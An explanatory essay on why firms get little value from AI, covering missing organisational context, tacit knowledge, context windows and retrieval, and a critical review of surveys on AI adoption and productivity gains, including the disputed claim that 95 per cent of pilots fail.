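# What keeps businesses from getting value from AI: organisational context, digitised records and in-house expertise

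## What an AI system needs to know to do a job in a firm

Organisational context consists of the facts, definitions, rules, history and habits of an organisation that a task depends on and that a general AI model does not know. A general AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write, reason, answer questions and produce software. Most large firms now use such models, yet in surveys from 2025 and 2026 most executives reported little effect on output or jobs. One explanation is that the models lack organisational context, so they can do the general part of a job but not the part specific to the firm.

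A hypothetical online retailer with 400 staff receives 2,000 refund requests a month. A clerk spends 12 minutes on each, which adds up to 400 hours a month, the work of two and a half full-time clerks at 160 hours each. The retailer would like AI to handle the requests.

A customer wants her money back for a $180 pair of boots that arrived 41 days ago. The written policy allows returns within 30 days. The order record confirms the price and delivery date, and shows that she has bought from the shop since 2017. A colleague promised her extra time on the phone, because the warehouse had run out of her size and she was waiting for an exchange. Clerks also tend to give customers of more than five years some leeway on the deadline, though this isn't written down. A refund above $150 needs approval from a team leader or, when the team leader is away, from a particular person in accounts, but the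 staff handbook still lists someone who left last year. A clerk who knew only the written policy would refuse the refund, while a good clerk who knows the rest would get one approval and pay it.

### What a model learns in training

Developers train a language model by making it repeatedly predict the next piece of text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. This gives it broad knowledge of what people have written and made available. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models on public internet material, data from partners, and information that its own researchers provide or generate, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. By default, it does not train on what business customers type into its products or on the answers they get. A model therefore learns what refund policies generally look like, and possibly the text of this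 retailer's policy if it is on a public web page, but it does not learn about the promise made on the phone.

Training also ends on a particular date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for one of the company's strongest models, gives that date as April 30, 2026. If the retailer shortened its return period in May, what the model learned about the policy is out of date, even though the policy is public.

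Private definitions cause trouble that is harder to notice, because the model has already learned the words. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (Avini and Trez, 2026) uses the example of a "qualified opportunity", a sales term whose ordinary meaning gives little hint of which prospects a given firm counts. At the retailer, the term might be "long-standing customer", which could mean five years since the first order or a certain number of orders. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), which discusses programmers at Yahoo, makes a similar point about software. A general model has learned the conventions of public code, but training it on more public code won't teach it a firm's private conventions. A firm can train a model further on its own records, which engineers call fine-tuning, but Avini and Trez consider this only a partial remedy because the model also picks up the gaps and biases in those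 records.

### How a firm can supply the rest

The alternative is to give the model the missing facts when it does the task. They have to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. Developers measure it in tokens, short chunks of text that average somewhat less than an English word. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra has 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A firm produces more text than that. If each of the invented retailer's 2,000 monthly requests left 500 words of emails and notes, a single month would overflow the window. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect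 that engineers call context rot, so somebody has to choose what goes in.

Retrieval, the usual way of choosing, means finding the relevant passages in an organisation's records and giving them to the model with the question. Typically, software cuts the documents into passages, indexes them by meaning, and picks the ones closest to the question. In the boots example, it would fetch the paragraph on the 30-day limit and perhaps one on exchanges. Bakal objects that closeness in meaning is a poor guide to what somebody needs in order to act. Avini and Trez add that retrieval is only as good as the collection it searches. Both objections seem fair, but the second matters more for the boots, because a search can't find a promise that nobody wrote down.

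An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases or code. On the refund request, it would look up the order, read the policy, compare the amount with the approval limit, ask the team leader, and then refund the customer and write to her. An agent can look for context it wasn't given, but only in systems that someone has given it access to. Newer products also let it carry material from one session to the next. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, from July 2026, lists memory and skills among the ways to do this. A skill is a package of instructions that the agent loads when a task needs them.

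It is worth giving an AI system more context than a folder of policies. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the term "process memory" for what a firm's process records accumulate over the years, including variants, old descriptions and business practices that still matter after the computer systems have changed. The context also has to indicate which claims to trust. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) uses the term "organizational context gap" for the lack of a representation of what an organisation knows about its own environment that tracks corroboration, authority, time and disagreement. The retailer's handbook is a small example of that gap, because it is an official document but wrongly lists an approver who has left.

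### Written and tacit knowledge

All these techniques need a record. Explicit knowledge is what people have put into words, numbers or drawings. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not written down, and often cannot fully put into words. The distinction comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His starting point in *The Tacit Dimension* was that "we can know more than we can tell".

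Polanyi's standard example is the bicycle. People can ride well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance (Polanyi 1962, *Tacit Knowing*). A rider who tips by an angle *a* at speed *v* must steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to *v*²/*a*, but nobody learns to ride by memorising this formula (Polanyi 1966, *The Logic of Tacit Inference*). Polanyi explains that cyclists rely on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. Attending to the acts themselves spoils the performance, much as pianists can paralyse themselves by concentrating on their fingers. People recognise a face among a million in the same way, usually without being able to tell how.

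Polanyi drew the stronger conclusion that written knowledge also depends on tacit knowledge. A learner can memorise a driving manual, but the text becomes useful only as the learner absorbs it into the skill of driving. In his words, "A wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable." If he is right, even the retailer's written policy depends on tacit knowledge. Suppose it excludes boots with more than light wear. A clerk knows what counts as light because she has handled hundreds of returned boots and seen what the team leader did with them.

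Machine learning weakens this argument but does not refute it. When nobody can describe a skill well enough for a programmer to write out its rules, a model may still be able to learn it from examples. But the firm must have those examples. A retailer that wants a model to assess returned boots, for instance, needs to have kept photographs of past returns with the decision made on each.

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka built a theory of how firms learn on Polanyi's distinction, and later developed it with Hirotaka Takeuchi. Nonaka (1994), in *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, described four ways in which one kind of knowledge gives rise to another:

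- Socialization passes tacit knowledge between people through shared experience, as when a new clerk sits beside an old one for a month.
- Externalization turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The old clerk, after some questioning, writes down when she bends the deadline.
- Combination sorts and merges explicit knowledge, for instance the returns policy and the courier's terms into one guide.
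- Internalization turns explicit knowledge into tacit knowledge. The new clerk works through cases with the guide until she no longer opens it.

Nonaka held that an organisation creates knowledge when it keeps all four modes of knowledge conversion going in a cycle. He thought earlier theories had neglected externalization, the conversion of tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, which he believed happens through repeated dialogue and the use of metaphor. Externalization is the critical step for AI because it produces text that a model can take in.

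Scholars dispute whether tacit knowledge can be converted into explicit knowledge. Nonaka and Takeuchi's well-known example of conversion is Matsushita's bread-making machine. The design group could not get the dough right until an engineer, Tanaka, worked alongside a luxury hotel's master baker and described his kneading as a "twisting stretch". The group then built a machine that imitated the movement. *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion* (Nonaka and von Krogh, 2009) sets out the objections to calling this conversion. Ribeiro and Collins denied that any took place, because neither the explanation nor the machine contains the baker's tacit knowledge. Hildreth and Kimble argued that if tacit knowledge is inexpressible, as they read Polanyi, nobody can ever write it down. Nonaka and von Krogh themselves place knowledge on a continuum, with some tacit knowledge close enough to the explicit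 end that people can become conscious of it.

A firm that wants an AI system to handle its refunds can do so without settling much of this dispute. Matsushita's machine needed one of the baker's movements but not the rest of what he knew. Of the unwritten things in the refund case, the colleague could state his promise in a sentence if asked, and the clerks could probably do the same for their leeway towards old customers. Only the judgement about wear is hard to put into words, as riding a bicycle is. How much of a firm's unwritten knowledge people could state if asked is an empirical question, and the answer strongly affects whether recording more will make AI useful.

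### The assistant's first day

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises treating Claude as "a brilliant but new employee" who does not yet know the firm's standards or how it does things. Anthropic suggests testing instructions by showing them to a colleague who knows little about the task. If the colleague would be confused, the model will be too. Suppose the invented retailer buys a general assistant, uploads its returns policy and switches it on.

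| What a good clerk uses | Where it is | Can the assistant see it on its first day? |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy | A document | Yes |
| The order record | The order database | No, until somebody connects the database |
| The promise on the phone | One colleague's memory | No |
| The leeway for old customers | The clerks' habits, with traces in past refunds | No |
| Who may approve what | A handbook, partly out of date, and custom | No, and the handbook alone would mislead it |

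The assistant has access to one of the five items, and it politely turns the customer down, in line with the policy. Connecting the database is ordinary engineering work and gives the assistant a second item, but it still turns her down. If she mentions the promise herself, the assistant cannot verify it.

A new clerk would ask a colleague. Staff can help the assistant in a similar way by correcting it. Bakal writes that a programming agent tends to break a convention of the firm, adjust when a person corrects it, and then break another rule that nobody had mentioned. Each round fills more of the context window with failed attempts, and the work of correcting the agent falls on the senior people who know the rules.

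### One explanation and its rivals

The explanation for the boots example also applies to the whole firm, and it has three parts. AI systems lack the organisational context that a job depends on. Much of that context has never been recorded digitally, so nobody can give it to them. And few firms have people who can build with AI, which means connecting a database, writing a guide for an agent and checking whether the results improved. The shortage of records would explain why uploading documents does not solve the problem, and the shortage of people would explain why firms leave even easy gaps open, such as the missing connection to the order database.

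Bakal states that the bottleneck is "not model capability but knowledge architecture". Avini and Trez likewise blame the lack of a structured foundation rather than the models. Both papers are more useful as statements of this hypothesis than as evidence for it. Avini and Trez call theirs a position paper, and both list a company, Care Intelligence, among their affiliations. Bakal reports a survey of 67 Yahoo engineers, who estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week when the firm's know-how was packaged for agents. The result is encouraging, but the survey doesn't show whether a stronger model without the packages would have done as well.

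Weak models could also explain why businesses get little value from AI. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the law blog Inside Privacy, models were less reliable on projects with many steps and still produced hallucinations, meaning confident falsehoods. If an agent gets each of five steps right 95 per cent of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, it completes about 77 per cent of requests without error. At that rate, about 450 of the invented retailer's 2,000 monthly requests would go wrong. However, the report dates from early 2026, and models have improved quickly since.

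Errors caused by a weak model should become less common as models improve. Errors caused by missing context should continue after a change of model, occur mostly on requests that need the missing fact, and disappear when someone supplies it.

Another possibility is that the AI works but the firm around it has not changed. Suppose the assistant cut the clerks' time from 12 minutes to 4, freeing about 267 hours a month. If every refund still waited two days for a team leader, and nobody gave the clerks other work, customers would notice no difference and the accounts would show no gain. Economists would say the retailer had skipped the complementary investment, the spending on data, skills and reorganised work that a new technology needs before it produces a return. This explanation overlaps with the three-part one, since both include data and skills, but they differ on whether better context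 would be enough if the work stayed the same.

It may also be too early for the gains to show. Firms need time to try things out, drop what fails and spread what works, and on this view the gains will come without any special effort to record what employees know. This explanation is hard to test, because any disappointing result so far is compatible with it, but the retailer's figures give it some support. Its 400 staff work about 64,000 hours a month, so even if AI took over every refund request entirely, it would free little more than half of one per cent of those hours, and an executive could truthfully report no visible effect on the firm.

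## How much value firms report so far

Company accounts do not separate out what AI contributed, so most of what economists know about its value comes from asking executives. The answers depend on who replies, how far back they look, and what counts as using AI or gaining from it. Because of such differences, two estimates of AI use by US businesses in late 2025, 18 and 78 per cent, can both be correct.

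### Executives in four countries

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives belong to standing panels run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. The US and British panels do not pay their members, and recruiters phone new members to confirm who they are. Paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80 per cent of respondents in one study cited in the paper. Over the past decade, average answers about sales and jobs from the US and British panels have also moved closely with national statistics.

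The executives picked from a list the kinds of AI their firm used. Sixty-nine per cent of firms used at least one, from 59 per cent in Australia to 78 per cent in the United States. The most common was text generation with language models, at 41 per cent. The list also covered machine learning on company data, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, so some of the 69 per cent may not use a chatbot. The executives themselves spent an average of about an hour and a half a week using AI, and 28 per cent of them did not use it.

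The researchers then asked how adopting AI had affected the firm's headcount and its sales per employee, their measure of productivity, over the past three years. More than 90 per cent of executives saw no effect on headcount, and 89 per cent saw none on productivity. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Yotzov and colleagues put the share at over 80 per cent, so both figures are in circulation. These percentages appear to cover all firms, including those without AI. If none of the firms without AI saw an effect, about one in six of those that use it (11 out of every 69) reported some change in productivity.

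Executives chose between five answers, from a fall of more than 5 per cent to a rise of more than 5 per cent. The researchers counted every small effect as 2.5 per cent and every large one as 7.5 per cent, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29 per cent over three years. That is about what would result if one firm in nine had gained 2.5 per cent and the others nothing. The categories are coarse for effects of this size. Suppose the invented retailer's assistant freed 267 of its 64,000 monthly working hours, and the firm shrank its staff to match. Sales per employee would rise by about 0.4 per cent. An executive who answered "no impact" would understate the gain, while a small positive answer would be counted as 2.5 per cent, about six times the actual gain.

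The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent on average over the next three years, and to cut jobs by 0.7 per cent. But 60 per cent of them expect no effect on productivity, a quarter expect a small gain and 12 per cent expect a gain above 5 per cent. The researchers count a small gain as 2.5 per cent and a gain above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent, so the quarter add about 0.6 points to the average and the 12 per cent add 0.9. Well over half of the forecast gain therefore comes from that 12 per cent.

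It is hard to know how far to trust this forecast. Yotzov and colleagues point out that the firms in their panels predict their own sales well. Forecast and actual sales growth are clearly related, but the slope is about 0.49, so a firm forecasting ten points more sales growth than another grows only about five points faster. Bold forecasts tend to overshoot, and forecasts about AI have no comparable track record. Employees and executives also disagree. About 3,000 US workers expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 0.9 per cent and jobs by 0.5 per cent, whereas US executives expected productivity to rise by 2.3 per cent and jobs to fall by 1.2 per cent.

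### Finance chiefs who report gains

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at US firms over almost the same months and found larger gains. Of these executives, 603 came from the CFO Survey, a quarterly panel run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. On average, respondents estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 per cent in 2025 alone and expected a gain of 3.0 per cent in 2026.

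The researchers also calculated the gain by asking executives by what percentage AI had changed their firm's revenue and employment, then subtracting the second figure from the first. If AI raised revenue by 1 per cent and cut staff by half a per cent, the implied gain in revenue per worker would be 1.5 per cent. This method gave an average gain of 0.6 per cent in 2025, a third of what the executives reported directly, and an expected gain of 1.8 per cent for 2026.

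Baslandze and colleagues think the gap arises because people work faster or better first and the revenue follows later. They note that the gains reported for 2025 are about the size of the implied gains expected for 2026, as they would be if the revenue arrived a year late. This is plausible, but the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so the match may only show that the executives are consistently optimistic. The gap may also arise because some of the time saved never produces anything that customers pay for.

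Firms gained unevenly, which neither average shows. The median firm reported no productivity gain for 2025, and the implied gain was zero or less for at least three-quarters of firms. Few firms had spent much on AI. The median firm, with revenue of $46 million and 118 employees, spent about $2,000 in 2025 and planned to spend about $35,000 in 2026. Spending $2,000 is unlikely to have visibly changed a business of that size.

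The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, while Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker, which an executive could easily take to mean the amount of work done. If the retailer's clerks processed refunds three times as fast but the firm sold no more boots, its finance chief could truthfully report a gain in the second survey and none in the first. The fairest comparison is between the implied gain of 0.6 per cent in one year and the 0.29 per cent over three years, since both depend on sales or revenue. The difference between them is small compared with the width of the answer categories.

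Some of the remaining difference between the two sets of findings may come from who replied. Only about a quarter of the CFO panel completed the AI questionnaire, and CFOs with something to say about AI may have been more likely to respond. Industry and firm size seem to matter little, because adjusting the sample to match the US economy barely changed the results. Country doesn't explain the difference either, since US executives in the four-country survey reported gains about as small as those reported in Britain and Germany. Baslandze and colleagues regard the two sets of findings as broadly in agreement.

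Their survey also hints at the role of organisational context. The executives rated how helpful AI was for 18 business tasks, from 0 (not helpful) to 2 (very helpful). Marketing and product development scored highest, at 0.95, while mergers and acquisitions, tax strategy and treasury work scored about 0.45, near the bottom. The researchers say the low-scoring tasks rely more on judgement, relationships and institutional knowledge. The low scores would fit with missing context being the obstacle, but the researchers did not test this, and finance chiefs may have had little occasion to try AI on a merger.

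The evidence on jobs agrees more closely. Baslandze and colleagues found essentially no effect on employment in 2025 and an expected fall of about 0.4 per cent in 2026, equal to roughly 500,000 US jobs. The US Census Bureau asked businesses whether AI had changed their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it, 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent saw no change. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier.

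### Why AI use is 18 per cent or 78 per cent

The adoption rate, the share of firms that say they use AI, matters here because only firms that use AI can report whether they get value from it. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey draws on a sample of 1.2 million US businesses. Every two weeks it goes to 200,000 of them, and about 20,000 reply. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed AI questions that the bureau added to the survey between November 2025 and early 2026. They found that 18 per cent of firms had used AI in at least one business function, compared with the 69 per cent that Yotzov and colleagues found, or 78 per cent in the United States alone.

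The wording of the questions explains some of the gap. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. About 10 per cent said yes. When the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", the rate rose to about 18 per cent. The increase came from the new wording, not a sudden rise in AI use, so the two series can't be read as one trend. Yotzov and colleagues set no two-week limit and asked about a list of technologies that included robotics.

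Firm size also affects how widespread AI use appears. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), shows that 95 per cent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees but account for only 27 per cent of employment. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms and 56 per cent of employment, and they use AI the most. Suppose the invented retailer, with its 400 staff, uses AI, and nine neighbouring shops with ten staff each do not. The adoption rate is then 10 per cent of firms, but 82 per cent when weighted by employment (400 of 490 staff).

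Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are the biggest reason for the gap. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose only from 18 to 32 per cent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap with the 78 per cent figure. The Census rate is low even among large firms, so most of the gap must come from the questions and the people answering them. Allen notes that about a tenth of Census respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI, and that senior executives may now feel pressure to say that it does.

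Some Census respondents probably don't know how much their colleagues use AI. In the analysis by Bonney and colleagues, firms whose workers use AI for their tasks account for 41 per cent of employment. Allen reports a household survey in which about 41 per cent of workers say they use generative AI for their job. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone in those firms used it. Allen doubts that unreported use by staff still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report high rates themselves. However, the people who fill in the Census form are not always executives.

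Payment records and surveys of large organisations give other figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives 55.9 per cent for the same month, using the Ramp AI Index, which counts business payments recorded by the payments company Ramp. It also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

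| Measure | Date | What counts as use | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, old Census question | Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | About 10% | Tabarrok |
| US firms, new Census question | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18%, or 32% weighted by employment | Bonney and colleagues |
| US workers | Nov 2025 | Generative AI used for work | 41% | Allen |
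| US firms, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 | Any AI technology on a list | 78%, or 54% for language models | Allen |
| US businesses in Ramp's records | Sept 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Organisations in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

The Census figure is the best guide to how many businesses use AI, as Allen recommends. The 78 per cent is closer to the share of the workforce whose employer has some form of AI, which Allen treats as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. The executive surveys support the claim that most large firms use AI, but the Census does not.

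The share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a chart of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) used the October 22 release to calculate an average of 40.7 per cent over the latest six surveys for firms with at least 250 employees. Retailers' use was lower, at about 14 per cent in the spring against 19.8 per cent for all businesses, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

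Use is also narrow. Of the US firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer of 15 business functions, according to Bonney and colleagues. This means that fewer than 8 per cent of all US firms used it in more than three. The most common uses were in sales and marketing (52 per cent of users), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent). Two-thirds of users relied on AI only to support people's work, not to take over any task entirely. Firms that used AI more broadly tended to be doing better commercially, but this does not show that AI helped, because thriving firms can also afford more experiments. In most firms, AI is involved in too little of the work for a large effect on the whole business to be likely, however good the organisational context.

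### What usage records show

Usage records do not depend on what survey respondents remember or know. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations and that each customer manages centrally. Three of the five researchers work at OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors. The study measures use mainly by the number of tokens the models wrote.

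Output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025 increased their output nearly fourfold, which accounted for about half of the growth. The rest came from new customers.

To see which firms adopt, the researchers matched customers to the financial records of US public companies. Adopters were larger and more valuable than other companies, and spent more, relative to their size, on research and on sales and administration. In adopting organisations, people in many kinds of job used ChatGPT, and early-career staff sent many more messages than senior colleagues. Staff mostly used it for writing, communication and pulling information together. These are largely general tasks, for which an assistant needs less knowledge of the firm, but the study did not measure how much context people supplied.

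This growth helps explain why the executive surveys found so little gain. If output rose at a steady rate, then in November 2025, when the surveys began, it was about three times its June level but less than half its level the following March. Executives looking back over three years were therefore mostly describing a period of light use. This supports the view that it is too early for gains to show, though heavier use may not bring them.

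Token counts don't measure how much value a firm gets from ChatGPT. If the retailer's clerks asked it to redraft each refund email five times, the count would soar and the customers would be no happier. The count also rises when a newer model writes longer answers. The usage records cover paid Enterprise accounts and leave out personal accounts, other suppliers' models, and software that firms build directly on OpenAI's models, so a company in the "non-adopter" group may use AI heavily, as Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge. The match with financial records doesn't show that ChatGPT made adopters valuable either, since they may well have been valuable before they bought it.

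### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail

The best-known figure on the value of AI is much weaker than any of these. In August 2025 Fortune magazine published Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), an article headlined with the claim that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Other outlets repeated the claim, and Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who later examined it, thinks it contributed to a fall in US technology shares.

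The source is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote for NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune's follow-up article, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), gave larger numbers than the report, with 150 executives interviewed and 350 employees surveyed.

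The 95 per cent figure seems to come from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool. The last column below is the number of successes divided by the number of pilots.

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Embedded or built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

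Only 5 per cent of organisations had successfully implemented a tool built for a specific task, but 80 per cent had never piloted one. As Wiblin points out, a quarter of those that had piloted one succeeded. The chart also doesn't support the claim in the report's summary that 95 per cent of organisations get "zero return". Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as successful only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved a modest amount of money counted as a failure. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who read the report several times and could not find where the 95 per cent came from.

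The sample is also too small to support such a figure. The report does not make clear whether the 5 per cent refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, but if it does, it means two or three of them. Even in a random sample, 3 successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 16 per cent, and people met at industry conferences are not a random sample. Wiblin adds that all four authors work on AI agents, and that the report recommends agents, and NANDA by name, as a remedy. Raynovich counters with more than 130 published case studies of firms that cite benefits from AI, but concedes that the collection favours successes.

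The weaker claim that many AI pilots stop early is easier to defend. Fortune cites a 2023 finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 88 per cent of AI pilots failed to reach production, and a 2025 finding by S&P Global that firms had abandoned 42 per cent of generative AI pilots. But a firm that drops a pilot may have learned, without spending much, that the idea was bad, and models have improved a great deal since these projects began.

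Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to how a firm works. Users complained that they had to supply too much context each time. One corporate lawyer preferred ChatGPT to her firm's $50,000 contract tool for first drafts, but did not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. This account is close to the view that AI fails because it lacks organisational context, but it comes from interviews, and the researchers have a stake in the remedy.

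They also found that organisations got tools bought from outside partners into use about 67 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for tools built in-house. They warn that firms which choose partners may differ in other ways, such as their experience of buying software, so the choice itself may not cause the difference. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the report's chart, which implies an overall success rate of 25 per cent, when it should lie between 33 and 67. Perhaps "deployment" was an easier test to pass than "successfully implemented". Or the figures may be shares of all deployments rather than success rates, since their table is headed "% of Deployments" and they add up to almost 100.

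## Finding out which obstacle matters most

Surveys that ask firms what keeps them from using AI, or from using it more, differ on the main obstacle. In two of four large surveys, the most common answer is a lack of skills, and in the other two it is that AI does not suit the business. Much of the difference arises because the surveys put the question to different groups of firms. Usage records and interviews with engineers provide other kinds of evidence, but a firm can't identify its own main obstacle from any of these sources. It can get closer by examining a sample of its own failures.

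### What firms say

The most quoted figures come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, which let firms give several reasons for not using AI. In 2025, 70.3 per cent of firms cited a lack of relevant expertise, 53.6 per cent cited uncertainty about the legal consequences, and 52.7 per cent cited fear of breaching data protection rules. Only 17.8 per cent said that AI was not useful to them.

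These percentages cover only firms that had considered AI but did not use it, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article by the AI Council at BCCI, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Such firms were 11.1 per cent of EU firms with ten or more employees, excluding farming, mining and finance. Out of every 1,000 firms, about 200 used AI, 111 had considered it without using it, and 689 had apparently never considered it. Of the 111, about 78 named expertise, 60 named legal uncertainty and 20 said AI was not useful. Firms naming expertise were therefore 70.3 per cent of this group but 7.8 per cent of all firms. The makeup of such a small group can also change quickly. In Bulgaria, where the group was under 5 per cent of firms, the share naming expertise rose by 11 points in a year, and it is unlikely that Bulgarian firms lost that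 much skill.

Medium-sized firms (50 to 249 employees) name obstacles somewhat more often. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute reports Eurostat's finding that 10.5 per cent of all such firms named a lack of expertise, 8 per cent data protection, 7.5 per cent legal uncertainty, 6.5 per cent a lack of the necessary data, and 6.4 per cent incompatible equipment or software. Only 2.1 per cent said AI was not useful, and Markeviciute concludes from this that most firms see its potential. That doesn't follow, because Eurostat has no answer from the firms that never considered AI, and a manager who thinks AI is useless has little reason to consider it.

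The main obstacle looks different when a survey includes small firms that have dismissed AI. For *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed a representative sample of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024. Among firms that did not use generative AI, 57 per cent said it did not suit their work, 54 per cent cited legal and copyright worries, 52 per cent feared what would happen to the information fed into a model, and 50 per cent cited a lack of skills.

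Other OECD work ranks skills higher. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* cites a December 2025 report in which half of small firms named a skills shortage as their main barrier, and takes this to mean that executives would adopt AI immediately if they could find someone to install it. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) lists time, maintenance costs and skills gaps as barriers for small firms. But the OECD contacted the 2,018 firms in that survey through online platforms, as Inc. Arabia notes, so they were more familiar with digital tools than most firms and probably included few that had ruled out AI.

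A survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro-area countries, which the European Central Bank and the European Commission ran in December 2025, covers a much wider group. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports the obstacles named by firms that used AI moderately, rarely or not at all. That is nearly all firms, since only 7 per cent called their use significant. A lack of AI skills was the most common obstacle, at 25 per cent. Nineteen per cent named concerns about data, privacy and ethics, and the same share named incompatible systems. Sixteen per cent saw no use for AI, 13 per cent distrusted its results and 9 per cent thought it cost more than it was worth. These shares add up to about 100, which suggests that each firm gave one main reason. Firms in the Eurostat survey could give several, so the gap between its 70 per cent and the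 euro-area survey's 25 per cent is smaller than it looks.

The US Census Bureau asked businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why not. In North Carolina, 56 per cent of businesses had no such plans, according to the state Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Smith (2026), in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI*, reports that 63 per cent of this group said AI was not applicable to their business. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next, at 22 per cent each. Only 7 per cent thought AI too expensive, and 6 per cent lacked skilled staff. North Carolina's figures on AI use and plans are close to the national ones, but less precise because the state's sample is smaller.

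| Survey | Firms that answered | Lack of skills | Legal or privacy worries | AI not useful or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 (AI Council at BCCI) | Considered AI but do not use it | 70% | 54% legal, 53% privacy | 18% |
| The same answers as a share of all firms | All EU firms with 10 or more staff | 8% | 6% each | 2% |
| Seven countries, late 2024 (OECD) | Small and medium-sized, not using generative AI | 50% | 54% legal, 52% use of their information | 57% |
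| Euro area, Dec 2025 (Ferrando and colleagues) | No, rare or moderate use of AI | 25% | 19%, including ethics | 16% |
| North Carolina, winter 2025–26 (Smith) | No plan to use AI | 6%, plus 22% lack of knowledge | 22% | 63% |

Firms far from using AI tend to call it irrelevant, while firms that have seriously considered it tend to cite a lack of skills. Small and large firms differ in a similar way. In the euro area, 23 per cent of firms with fewer than ten employees saw no use for AI, compared with 8 per cent of those with more than 250. Among the large firms, 26 per cent cited a lack of skills, 23 per cent incompatible systems and 23 per cent ethical or privacy concerns.

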